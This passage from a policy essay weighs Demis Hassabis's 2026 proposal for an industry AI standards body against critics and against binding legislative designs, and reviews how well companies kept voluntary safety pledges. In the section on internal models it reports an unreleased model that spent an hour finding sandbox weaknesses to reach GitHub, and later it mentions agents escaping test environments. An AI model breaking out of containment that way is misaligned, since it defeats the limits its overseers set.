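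In the regulation of brokers, the SEC supervised the private body, reviewed its rules and kept authority over consequential decisions (Cato Institute, 2026). Hassabis also asked for federal oversight, but a supervisor would have little to enforce during the voluntary stage, and the version that the companies took forward in the autumn had no supervisor.

If it stayed voluntary, the new body could end up close to something the industry already has. Every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that the forum lacks the statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight that separate a self-regulatory organisation from voluntary self-regulation. In its voluntary stage, the new body would add useful shared tests, but it would also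 lack compulsory membership.

Supporters of a gradual start can point to FINRA's predecessors. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* says Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983, and argues that AI can likewise begin with voluntary membership while the body learns what works. It also insists that federal review must be "load-bearing rather than nominal", which is close to Wildeford's point. If AGI is a few years away, though, AI policy does not have the decades that securities regulation had.

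### Models that stay inside the company

Eli Tyre, a commentator on AI risk, asked whether a company would be exempt if it built a frontier model, never released it, and used it internally to develop even more powerful AI. It apparently would be under the essay's wording, since both the voluntary review and the later requirement to pass apply to models headed for release. Aaron Scher, who works on technical governance at MIRI, made the same objection and added that much of the risk lies in internal deployment.

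OpenAI supplied an example within days of the essay. It was testing an unreleased model internally in a sandbox, a closed environment without wider internet access. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post an experiment's results, one of which named GitHub, a public site for sharing code. According to Kahn, the model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then used them to reach GitHub and post the result. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and developed new safeguards. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come after both the incident and OpenAI's response.

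Hassabis's plan covers some of what companies do internally, since it encourages good practices and its slowdown would apply to development as well as release. These provisions help, but the body would have trouble knowing when to call for a slowdown if nobody outside the company had seen the most worrying models. Extending the review to models before their internal use would close much of this gap without requiring changes to the rest of the design.

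### One country first

The third part of the complaint is that no binding international agreement backs the plan, and Hassabis once came close to saying the same. At a summit in Paris, he told Axios (2025) that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement was getting harder to reach. He compared the problem to climate change. By that standard, a US body cannot be enough by itself, and in his essay he says only that it would ideally spur other countries towards a consensus.

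There are two decent replies. In *AI*, a blog post on who should lead on the technology, Kellerman thinks Hassabis concluded that starting in one country is better than not starting at all. Kahn adds that a strict American standard might spread without a treaty, as happens with medicines, where many countries' regulators rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. This could work for models that companies want to sell, but not for models a government builds for itself.

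### What happens to a model that fails

Soares mainly objected that Hassabis proposed to find out whether models are dangerous but had "no plan for what to do once they are". Taken literally, that is too harsh, because the proposal includes a later requirement to pass the evaluations and a possible slowdown.

Soares is right about the period before the duty to pass takes effect, though, because a developer could read a bad report and launch anyway. Even after the duty takes effect, a model that failed would still exist. Its developer could keep using it internally or offer it in other countries, and a thief could steal it.

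The slowdown would answer Soares better than any other part of the plan, but Hassabis gives it half a sentence and does not say what would trigger it, how long it would last or what the companies would have to stop doing. Scher doubted that the body could enact, verify or enforce a slowdown, and noted that it was unclear which parts of the plan were voluntary. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. When Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

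Hassabis is confident that researchers can solve the technical problems, but only if they have "the time and space" to do so, which he writes they currently lack. A review of up to 30 days gives them very little extra time. A slowdown would give them more, so his optimism depends heavily on the slowdown, the least developed part of his plan.

### What others would accept

The premise that a response should match the stakes does not account for the position of the person making the proposal. Hassabis cannot pass a law or sign a treaty. He spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of rival companies and European officials before he published anything, and the administration had ruled out anything like a licensing agency. Demanding a treaty might have satisfied his critics but lost him the people whose consent he needed. On this defence, he asked for as much as he thought he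 could get, and the quick endorsements from rivals suggest that he judged fairly well what they would accept.

This is a good but incomplete defence against the reproach. Amodei published his more demanding call for a federal agency within the same five weeks, and this did not shut Anthropic out of the discussion. The administration also declined to adopt Hassabis's milder plan, so his moderation seems to have achieved less than he hoped, though he could not have known that in July.

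The defence is a much weaker answer to the warning. Political conditions limit what one can ask of a government this year, but they do not stop anyone from saying what would be enough. Hassabis could have presented the standards body as a first step and named later ones, such as testing before internal use and an agreement with China. Others were already calling for measures on that scale. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) set his proposal beside "Plan A", which calls for international coordination to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in every domain. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* identifies Plan A as a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

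What others will accept can also change quickly. A proposal that suited the politics of July was already modest by September. By then Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all publicly endorsed Amodei's call to slow frontier development, after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly escaped their test environments. In October Hassabis described the hacking incidents as "early warning shots" and said that bigger ones could arrive within a year or two (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026).

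### What Google could do alone

Mowshowitz applauded Hassabis's statement but warned that calls on others to act, "without any consequences following", risk becoming "only cheap talk". In game theory, cheap talk is a statement the speaker gives up nothing to make, and listeners learn little from it about what the speaker will do. Mowshowitz made the remark at the end of a long discussion of Google's contract with the US military, which the company had signed over the objections of hundreds of its staff. He thought the contract broke the conditions on which Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google, while Hassabis maintained that DeepMind's principles had not changed.

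Whether the charge is fair depends on which parts of the plan require others to act. A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Lawfare describes this as a collective action problem, in which developers keep giving up some safety until they have a lawful way to coordinate. No company can impose a duty on its competitors or negotiate a treaty, so it would be unreasonable to blame Hassabis for asking governments to do these things.

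Google could carry out other parts of the plan without anyone's permission. It could submit every frontier model to outside testers before using it internally, publish their reports, and promise not to release a model that fails. These steps would have drawbacks for Google, but probably tolerable ones. Google announced its Gemini 3.5 Pro model in May and still had not released it in late July, reportedly because it was not good enough on some coding benchmarks. If Google can delay a model for two months to improve its coding scores, it can presumably wait 30 days for a safety review. OpenAI went further in September and cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns.

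A short statement on biological risk that Google DeepMind published around the same time shows the difference between asking governments to act and acting itself. Its three aims are to prevent misuse of the company's models, detect new outbreaks quickly and respond to them decisively. The last two are mostly work for governments, and the company asks them for new laws. Preventing misuse is the company's own job, but Mowshowitz observed that it was vague about its methods, partly for good reason, since details could help an attacker. He pointed out that Anthropic uses much more conspicuous filters against the same danger. Either Google's protections are too weak, its models are not yet capable enough to need more, or Anthropic is wasting effort. Readers of the statement cannot tell which, but an outside evaluator with proper access might, and Google could invite one without waiting for a standards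 body.

In Google's favour, it had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, so it was already doing a little of what Hassabis later recommended. According to Lawfare, Google had also proposed its own FINRA-style framework in June, which makes the idea company policy as well as Hassabis's own view. His personal power to commit the company has probably shrunk since then. In August he handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (The Innermost Loop, *Welcome to August 5, 2026*, 2026). The criticism therefore applies more to Google than to Hassabis, and it concerns the steps Google could take alone.

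### The argument for a halt

Some critics think improving the plan would miss the point. Connor Leahy, the US director of the campaign group ControlAI, agreed with Hassabis that the risks need urgent action but wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence instead of giving the industry regulatory power. In the Modern CTO podcast episode *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he argues that a ban may be safer than pretending we already understand the technology. Scher called the plan "far too little too late". He argued that anyone who believes in an extinction threat, a timeline of a few years and change on the scale of ten Industrial Revolutions should conclude that the world should back off.

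Testing a drug makes sense because some drugs pass, and because a company can fix or abandon one that fails. Leahy and Scher think superintelligence is different because nobody knows how to control a system much more intelligent than its overseers. If they are right, an honest evaluator would have to fail every such system, and an evaluator who passed one would probably have been fooled, so it would be safer not to build such systems.

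MIRI's *The Problem* states the belief behind this position, that human extinction is the default outcome if governments do not halt development. MIRI therefore seeks a worldwide shutdown of frontier development and considers anything less inadequate. Hassabis's faith that human ingenuity can solve any problem does not reassure Scher. Borrowing a comparison from the AI safety communicator Rob Miles, Scher said that if an asteroid had been heading for Earth 200 years ago, people would have been just as ingenious as they are now and would still have died.

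In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous AI advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while keeping access to current, safe applications. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states. He recalls that before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was extremely small, but AI scientists who warn of extinction have no such calculation. He also says the AI Security Institute cannot defend the country against superintelligence through voluntary evaluations.

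Anyone who shares these critics' estimate of the danger has a strong reason to share their conclusion. But the case for a halt assumes that superintelligence would probably be uncontrollable, that testing and further research would not change this in time, and that states could agree on a halt and catch those who cheat. Agreement and enforcement would be especially hard, because a government that secretly continued could gain a decisive advantage. Mowshowitz's verdict requires none of these assumptions, since someone who doubts any of them can still see that a voluntary review of models meant for release is not enough to address the danger Hassabis describes. Mowshowitz himself wrote that one need not agree with Scher and Leahy to know that there is a long way to go.

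A person can support a prohibition without rejecting the standards body. Like Browne, Yoshua Bengio signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is wide public consent and a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. About nine months later, he responded to Hassabis's plan by asking for a roadmap rather than rejecting the plan. A country that had agreed to a halt would still need people who can tell how capable a model is, if only to know whether a developer had violated the halt.

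## The case for binding rules from the start

Passing a law is a more ordinary option that falls between a voluntary review and a worldwide halt. People who want binding rules from the start mostly agree with Hassabis that outside testing is useful. They object to letting companies refuse it at first, because they expect companies to face the most pressure to refuse when a model most needs testing.

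In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 he thought a detailed statute would probably miss the real dangers and create pointless paperwork, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026, Amodei had decided that transparency was not enough. He had concluded from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview that frontier models were already a serious danger to cybersecurity, and he thought biological risks might soon follow.

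His argument for acting now is mostly about speed. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. If he is right, a legislature that waits for the tests to mature before it starts drafting a law will finish too late. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to hurry, but must still explain why a company should be free to refuse a test in the meantime.

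### Two developers and a test

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model. Each can test it properly or skip the test and save time. The numbers are invented and stand for whatever a company cares about, such as profit or market share. Each cell gives one company's result, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | 6 |
| Company skips | 13 | 8 |

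If the rival tests, the company gets 13 by skipping and 10 by testing. If the rival skips, it gets 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. The company does better by skipping whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival, so both skip and get 8 each, though they would have got 10 each if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither chief executive is reckless or dishonest and both sincerely wish everyone would test.

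A law can change the payoffs by fining any company that skips testing. The company will then compare what it gains by skipping with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Against a rival that tests, it gains 3 by skipping, so the expected fine has to be more than 3. If the authority catches half of all skips, the fine must be above 6, and if it catches one in ten, above 30. Once the expected fine is high enough, each company does better by testing even if it doesn't trust the other.

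If the fine is slightly too low, one company tests while the other skips testing and takes advantage of it. With an expected fine of 2.5, a company still does better by skipping if its rival tests (10.5 against 10), but it now does better by testing if its rival skips (6 against 5.5). The company that tests ends up with the lower payoff, 6 against 10.5.

Defenders of voluntary schemes can fairly reply that companies release models repeatedly, so a company that breaks its word will be worse off later. Suppose each company tests as long as the other does, and that after a single skip neither ever tests again. A company that skips gains 3 now but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 8 instead of 10. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today, which is at least 3 only if *d* is 0.6 or more.

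So promises can hold without any law, and 0.6 is not hard to reach. A firm that expects to sell models for decades would normally value its next release at well over 60% of its current one.

A company has less reason to keep its promise when it thinks its next model will decide the race, because there may be no later rounds to lose. If a company would normally value the next round at 0.9 but sees a 50% chance that this release will settle the race, it values the next round at only 0.45, which is too low to sustain the promise. The people running frontier developers are unusually likely to think this way. Amodei expects his "country of geniuses" within a year or two if present trends continue, and an executive who believes that has less reason than most executives to protect a reputation for the 2030s.

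Promises also depend on each company seeing what the other does. If a rival notices only half of the tests a company skips, the company must value the next round at least 0.75 times as much as the current one for its promise to hold. If the rival notices none, the promise fails however much the company values future rounds. This matters a great deal for a developer's internal tests, because a competitor cannot tell a thorough test from a hurried one.

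A law has the same weakness, because authorities cannot fine a company for a skipped test they never discover. But a law can make discovery more likely in ways that a rival company cannot. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes giving developers' unredacted risk reports to outside evaluators, protecting employees who report problems, and making it illegal to lie about required tests.

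The game leaves out the fact that testing can pay for itself. A company saves money by finding a bug before its customers do, so it does not need the threat of a fine to look for ordinary bugs. Catastrophic risks are different because they are rare. A company could skip the test for a biological weapon ten times in a row, suffer nothing, and conclude that the test was a waste of time.

### What a pledge cannot fix

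The payoffs in the game include only the two developers' gains and losses. Suppose both developers got 11 instead of 8 by skipping testing. They would be happy not to test and would have no reason to make each other promises, but the danger to everyone else would be the same. A pledge among companies can solve a problem they share, but they have much less reason to solve one that falls on outsiders.

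Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants companies to pay for the damage their AI causes. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, his principle is "if you break it, you pay for it", and his examples are an AI agent that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that the bill would make developers liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

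Liability of this kind is useful because it gives companies a reason to avoid harming outsiders without requiring an official to approve each model, but it is much weaker against the worst outcomes. A developer whose model helped to start a pandemic could not pay for the damage, and since bankruptcy limits what it can lose, it has too little reason to prevent the largest harms. This is a reason to have testing before release as well as lawsuits afterwards.

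A pledge also doesn't bind companies that never signed it, and even one such company can make it harder for all the signatories to keep their word. In the game, a company that tests while its rival skips gets 6 when it could have had 8. SAFA, the planned industry body, would face this problem from the start, because Meta would probably be outside its first round of evaluations.

Finally, the executives whom a voluntary promise restrains can also rewrite it. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, a "voluntary framework". It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. A policy on a fast-moving technology ought to change, so frequent revision is not a sign of bad faith. But a company can't repeal a law on its own. Congress can, though it has to do so in public.

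### What happens after the test

A duty to test would stop developers from skipping the test, but they might then face the same problem when deciding whether to act on the results. Suppose both developers test their models and get bad results. Each must now decide whether to delay its launch to fix the fault, and delaying would lose it the same lead that testing did. The numbers in the table could apply to this second choice just as well as to the first. Proposals for binding rules therefore differ most in what they let an authority do after a bad result.

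OpenAI would give the authority the least power. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its 2 June blueprint for federal law, proposes a compulsory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment to do it. CAISI would recommend fixes but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

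OpenAI's blueprint does include some measures that Hassabis's plan lacks. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers' most capable internal deployments, and federal agencies could use a frontier system only after it had been through a recognised evaluation.

The most detailed criticism of the blueprint is Khan's (2026) *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan argues that what OpenAI calls "mandatory" is closer to "advisory", because the evaluator cannot withhold permission. The blueprint would still provide a well-funded government team that attacks models and a duty to disclose what it finds. Khan thinks this could work for most of the risks but calls it the weakest point of the design for catastrophes, since neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit would undo one.

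The missed-deadline rule troubles Khan even more because it lets models through when CAISI's evaluators are busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The blueprint would also have federal law replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, developers would temporarily face neither state rules nor a functioning federal one.

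The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill that Hawley introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would penalise developers that refuse to take part in testing. It would apply to any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations). The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers would have to join it and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Testers with the skills of sophisticated attackers would then try to defeat the model's safeguards, and the developer would get a formal report. A company that did not take part would be barred from releasing its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it released the model anyway.

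The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model after a terrible report. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because it penalizes developers that withhold information. The *Review* also notes that the bill provides no new money.

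A fine of at least $1 million a day comes to at least $365 million a year. That minimum would ruin a small company, but a developer that expected to earn billions by being first might treat it as a cost of doing business. Anthropic's proposal is better on this point because its penalties would rise with a company's global revenue and repeated violations.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill rightly makes the learning period compulsory. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results and possibly including licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Companies could keep their most worrying models out of Hassabis's voluntary stage, but under the bill they could not lawfully withhold those models from testing once they had decided to release them.

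The bill's ban covers any release outside the developer's custody, including open-source release, but not internal deployment. However, its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to begin a large training run, so officials could probably demand information about a model that the company never meant to sell.

### An agency that can block

Amodei's essay goes further than either proposal. He wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants the authorities to block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other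 three worse. The tester could be the agency itself or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic published alongside the essay, is less like aircraft certification than the essay suggests. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has approved it. Under the framework, a developer would not need approval before each release, and the agency could act only after a violation. It could act if the developer failed to complete or publish the required reports and evaluations, or chose an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest. It could also act if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the evidence showed a significant risk of catastrophe from the model as deployed. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the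 violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

If the evaluator runs out of time, OpenAI would let the developer release the model, while Anthropic would treat the unfinished evaluation as grounds for action against the developer.

Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court and forbidding it to act on its own opinion of the risk. In his essay, Amodei asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". This caution soon gained support when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 just after the essay appeared (Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, 2026).

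By November the proposed power had become quite narrow. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth danger in June, would therefore no longer be enough by itself to block a model.

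A judge is a sensible protection against an official with a grudge. But it may be very difficult to prove before release that a model will probably cause a disaster soon, so the government might hardly ever be able to use its power. As the law firm notes, no disclosed incident has caused that much damage or widespread deaths. If officials had to wait for one, the law would lose much of the intended benefit of testing before release.

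Compulsory audits before release would put the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator would set a safety standard, and an independent auditor would check each covered model against it. The developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is below a stated level. If the auditor was not convinced, the developer could not release the model. Developers would also have to report incidents after release.

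The audit rule could start with the ten or twelve companies that spend the most on AI, and a state could adopt it without waiting for Congress. California is the obvious candidate because most of the leading American developers are based there. To the objection that the tests are immature, supporters reply that regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear power set requirements first, which gave companies a reason to improve the science. Those precedents are encouraging, but an auditor still has to decide what counts as convincing evidence today, and someone has to choose the acceptable level of risk.

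The designs can be compared by who may stop a release and what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe.

| Design | What the developer must do | Who can stop a release | If the evaluation is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Submit to evaluation and publish the findings | The developer | The developer may release after the deadline |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Take part and hand over information | The law bars release only if the developer does not take part | The developer may apparently release if it is cooperating |
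| Anthropic's June framework | Test, report and engage an outside evaluator | An agency, possibly only through a court | The agency may act against the developer |
| Compulsory audit before release | Convince an independent auditor | The regulator | The developer must wait |

Politicians have moved slowly towards the stronger designs. In September, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing government auditors, a duty on developers to take reasonable precautions, and a role for federal courts in blocking releases. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the election. By December there were three serious proposals for a Commerce Department regulator that could block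 dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law, but one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release, which is close to the compulsory audit.

### Objections to acting now

Rules written by a legislature may soon go out of date. For example, developers may learn to build dangerous models with fewer than the 10^26 operations specified in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition, but the Energy Secretary could not change that definition until Congress enacted a resolution approving the new one. Anthropic's framework avoids this by having an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and perhaps later move to a threshold based on what models can do.

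A drawback of that reply is that changing a binding rule takes time because, as Khan explains, an agency normally has to consult the public and give its reasons. This procedure also makes it harder for companies to get a rule changed quietly in their favour. But it would be too slow for tests that change every quarter, so the tests would have to stay out of the formal rules.

The objection about incumbents is that large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators and small ones can't. Khan compares OpenAI's requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it is about to join the frontier. Suspicion is reasonable when market leaders ask for rules that their future competitors will have to follow.

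The usual reply is to exempt small companies, but which companies are spared depends on how the exemption is drafted. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Its computing threshold is lower than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's, but it would probably spare more start-ups. The bill has no revenue test, and it counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer, so a small firm that adapted a large open model might have to join the programme. Public or pooled funding for evaluators would further reduce the burden on small firms.

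A voluntary scheme doesn't remove the advantage either, because the largest companies usually write its standards. Hawley made this complaint about the industry's proposals in September, when he said "No to them writing the regulations." A law at least gives smaller companies a chance to object before the rules take effect.

Delay has real drawbacks, and the best example comes from Amodei's own essay. He wants to regulate AI on the model of aircraft and medicines, but he also complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators. Patients who could have used the drug go without it during that time. An AI model that can find software vulnerabilities is also useful to the people who have to fix them, so releasing it late could leave hospitals and banks less secure. House Speaker Mike Johnson expressed a broader version of this worry when he said that Congress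 should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Supporters can reply that they want to test a few models for a few dangers, and that nobody is proposing an eight-year wait. A shared rule also removes much of the commercial harm of delay. A developer that waits a month while its rival launches may lose customers for good, but if both wait, neither loses ground to the other. The public still loses a month of useful products, which seems reasonable for a serious check of biological weapons risk but not for a check of a slightly better spreadsheet assistant. The law therefore needs a narrow scope and enough evaluators to keep the wait short. If an evaluation overruns, Khan's limited extension looks better than automatic release or an indefinite wait.

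Foreign developers are the hardest problem for binding rules. MeriTalk notes that many of Hawley's Republican colleagues have stressed the need to stay competitive with China, and a law that slowed American companies while Chinese ones carried on could give up an American lead without making the world safer. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would reach some foreign developers because it applies to anyone who releases a covered model in interstate or foreign commerce. OpenAI's proposed ban would keep foreign suppliers from selling unevaluated systems to federal agencies. Neither would do much about a developer with no American assets that puts its model on a foreign website for anyone to download.

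A voluntary American scheme would not cover foreign developers either, and it would leave American companies free to skip the test. Foreign competition therefore counts against binding rules only to the extent that they slow American developers more than a voluntary scheme would. If the leading American models are more than a month or two ahead, a review of about that length would not lose the lead. If the lead is shorter than the review, the case for a purely national rule is weaker, and its supporters would need either a faster review or an agreement with the other countries that build frontier models.

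## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

Frontier developers have made public safety promises since 2023, long enough to check whether concern for their reputation makes them keep those promises, as defenders of voluntary schemes expect. The record is mixed and easy to misread because a promise can fail in at least four ways. A company may break it, fulfill it late, rewrite it before it comes due, or promise something too vague or secret for outsiders to verify. A late report is less serious than a missing one, and a company may have kept a promise that outsiders cannot verify.

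### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models can do.

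In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They used only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

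The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have carried out most of the others and published nothing about them. The lowest-scoring commitment was protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Companies have a good reason not to describe their security measures in public, and some of the signatories barely develop models. Wang and colleagues answer that each of the security questions was satisfied by at least one company, so the others could probably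 disclose more without making their weights easier to steal. Even so, most of those zeros mean that outsiders can't verify whether the company kept the commitment.

The high scores also may not show that promises change what companies do. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and found more red-teaming and watermarking but "no meaningful transparency or accountability". Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed their answers and later co-wrote the scoring study, said it was unclear whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway.

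### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The next major promise is easier to check because it had a deadline. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that later signatories brought the total to 20 by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

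*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that four companies had frameworks in September 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a start-up called Magic. By May 2025, 12 companies had them, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The increase came in the eight months around the deadline companies had publicly promised to meet, which suggests that the promise did some good.

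Progress then seems to have stopped. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that in November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese ones (MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, still counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026. This is the clearest case of companies breaking a promise, and none of them was fined.

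The 12 companies that published a framework kept that promise, but it is harder to tell whether they follow their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in a young field. They were more worried that the wording was too vague to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

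### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul signatories also promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part. The best-known dispute over these promises concerns Google.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and within days offered it to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, TIME reported. It published no safety report. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card (another name for a system card) at the production launch.

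Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called its safety information "meager", according to Fortune. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The new pages mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

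In August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, signed by 63 British parliamentarians (press reports said 60). The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say who tested each model and when.

Google rejected the accusation. It replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as private testers. But it said it had given the model to UK AISI only after the March release.

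Google has a fair defence on the wording, since the disputed passages set no date for a report and "as appropriate" lets the company decide how much outside testing it needs. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* partly concedes this by saying that Google violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. Its other charge, that Google did not explain the role of governments, is harder to answer. Reporters asked Google directly about UK AISI in April, but Google did not confirm the institute's involvement until August, five months after the release. So Google kept this promise late and under pressure. UK AISI's testing also started late, which matters more than the late paperwork because a test that begins after a release cannot affect the decision to release.

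Other companies fell short in similar ways. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as for Google's card. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. By the end of August 2025, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July.

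Two of these cases were disputes over what the promise covered. Google said that an experimental release did not yet require a report, and OpenAI said that its model was not a frontier model. Either company may have been sincere, but a company that makes a voluntary promise also gets to interpret it, whereas a court could overrule a company's interpretation of a law.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

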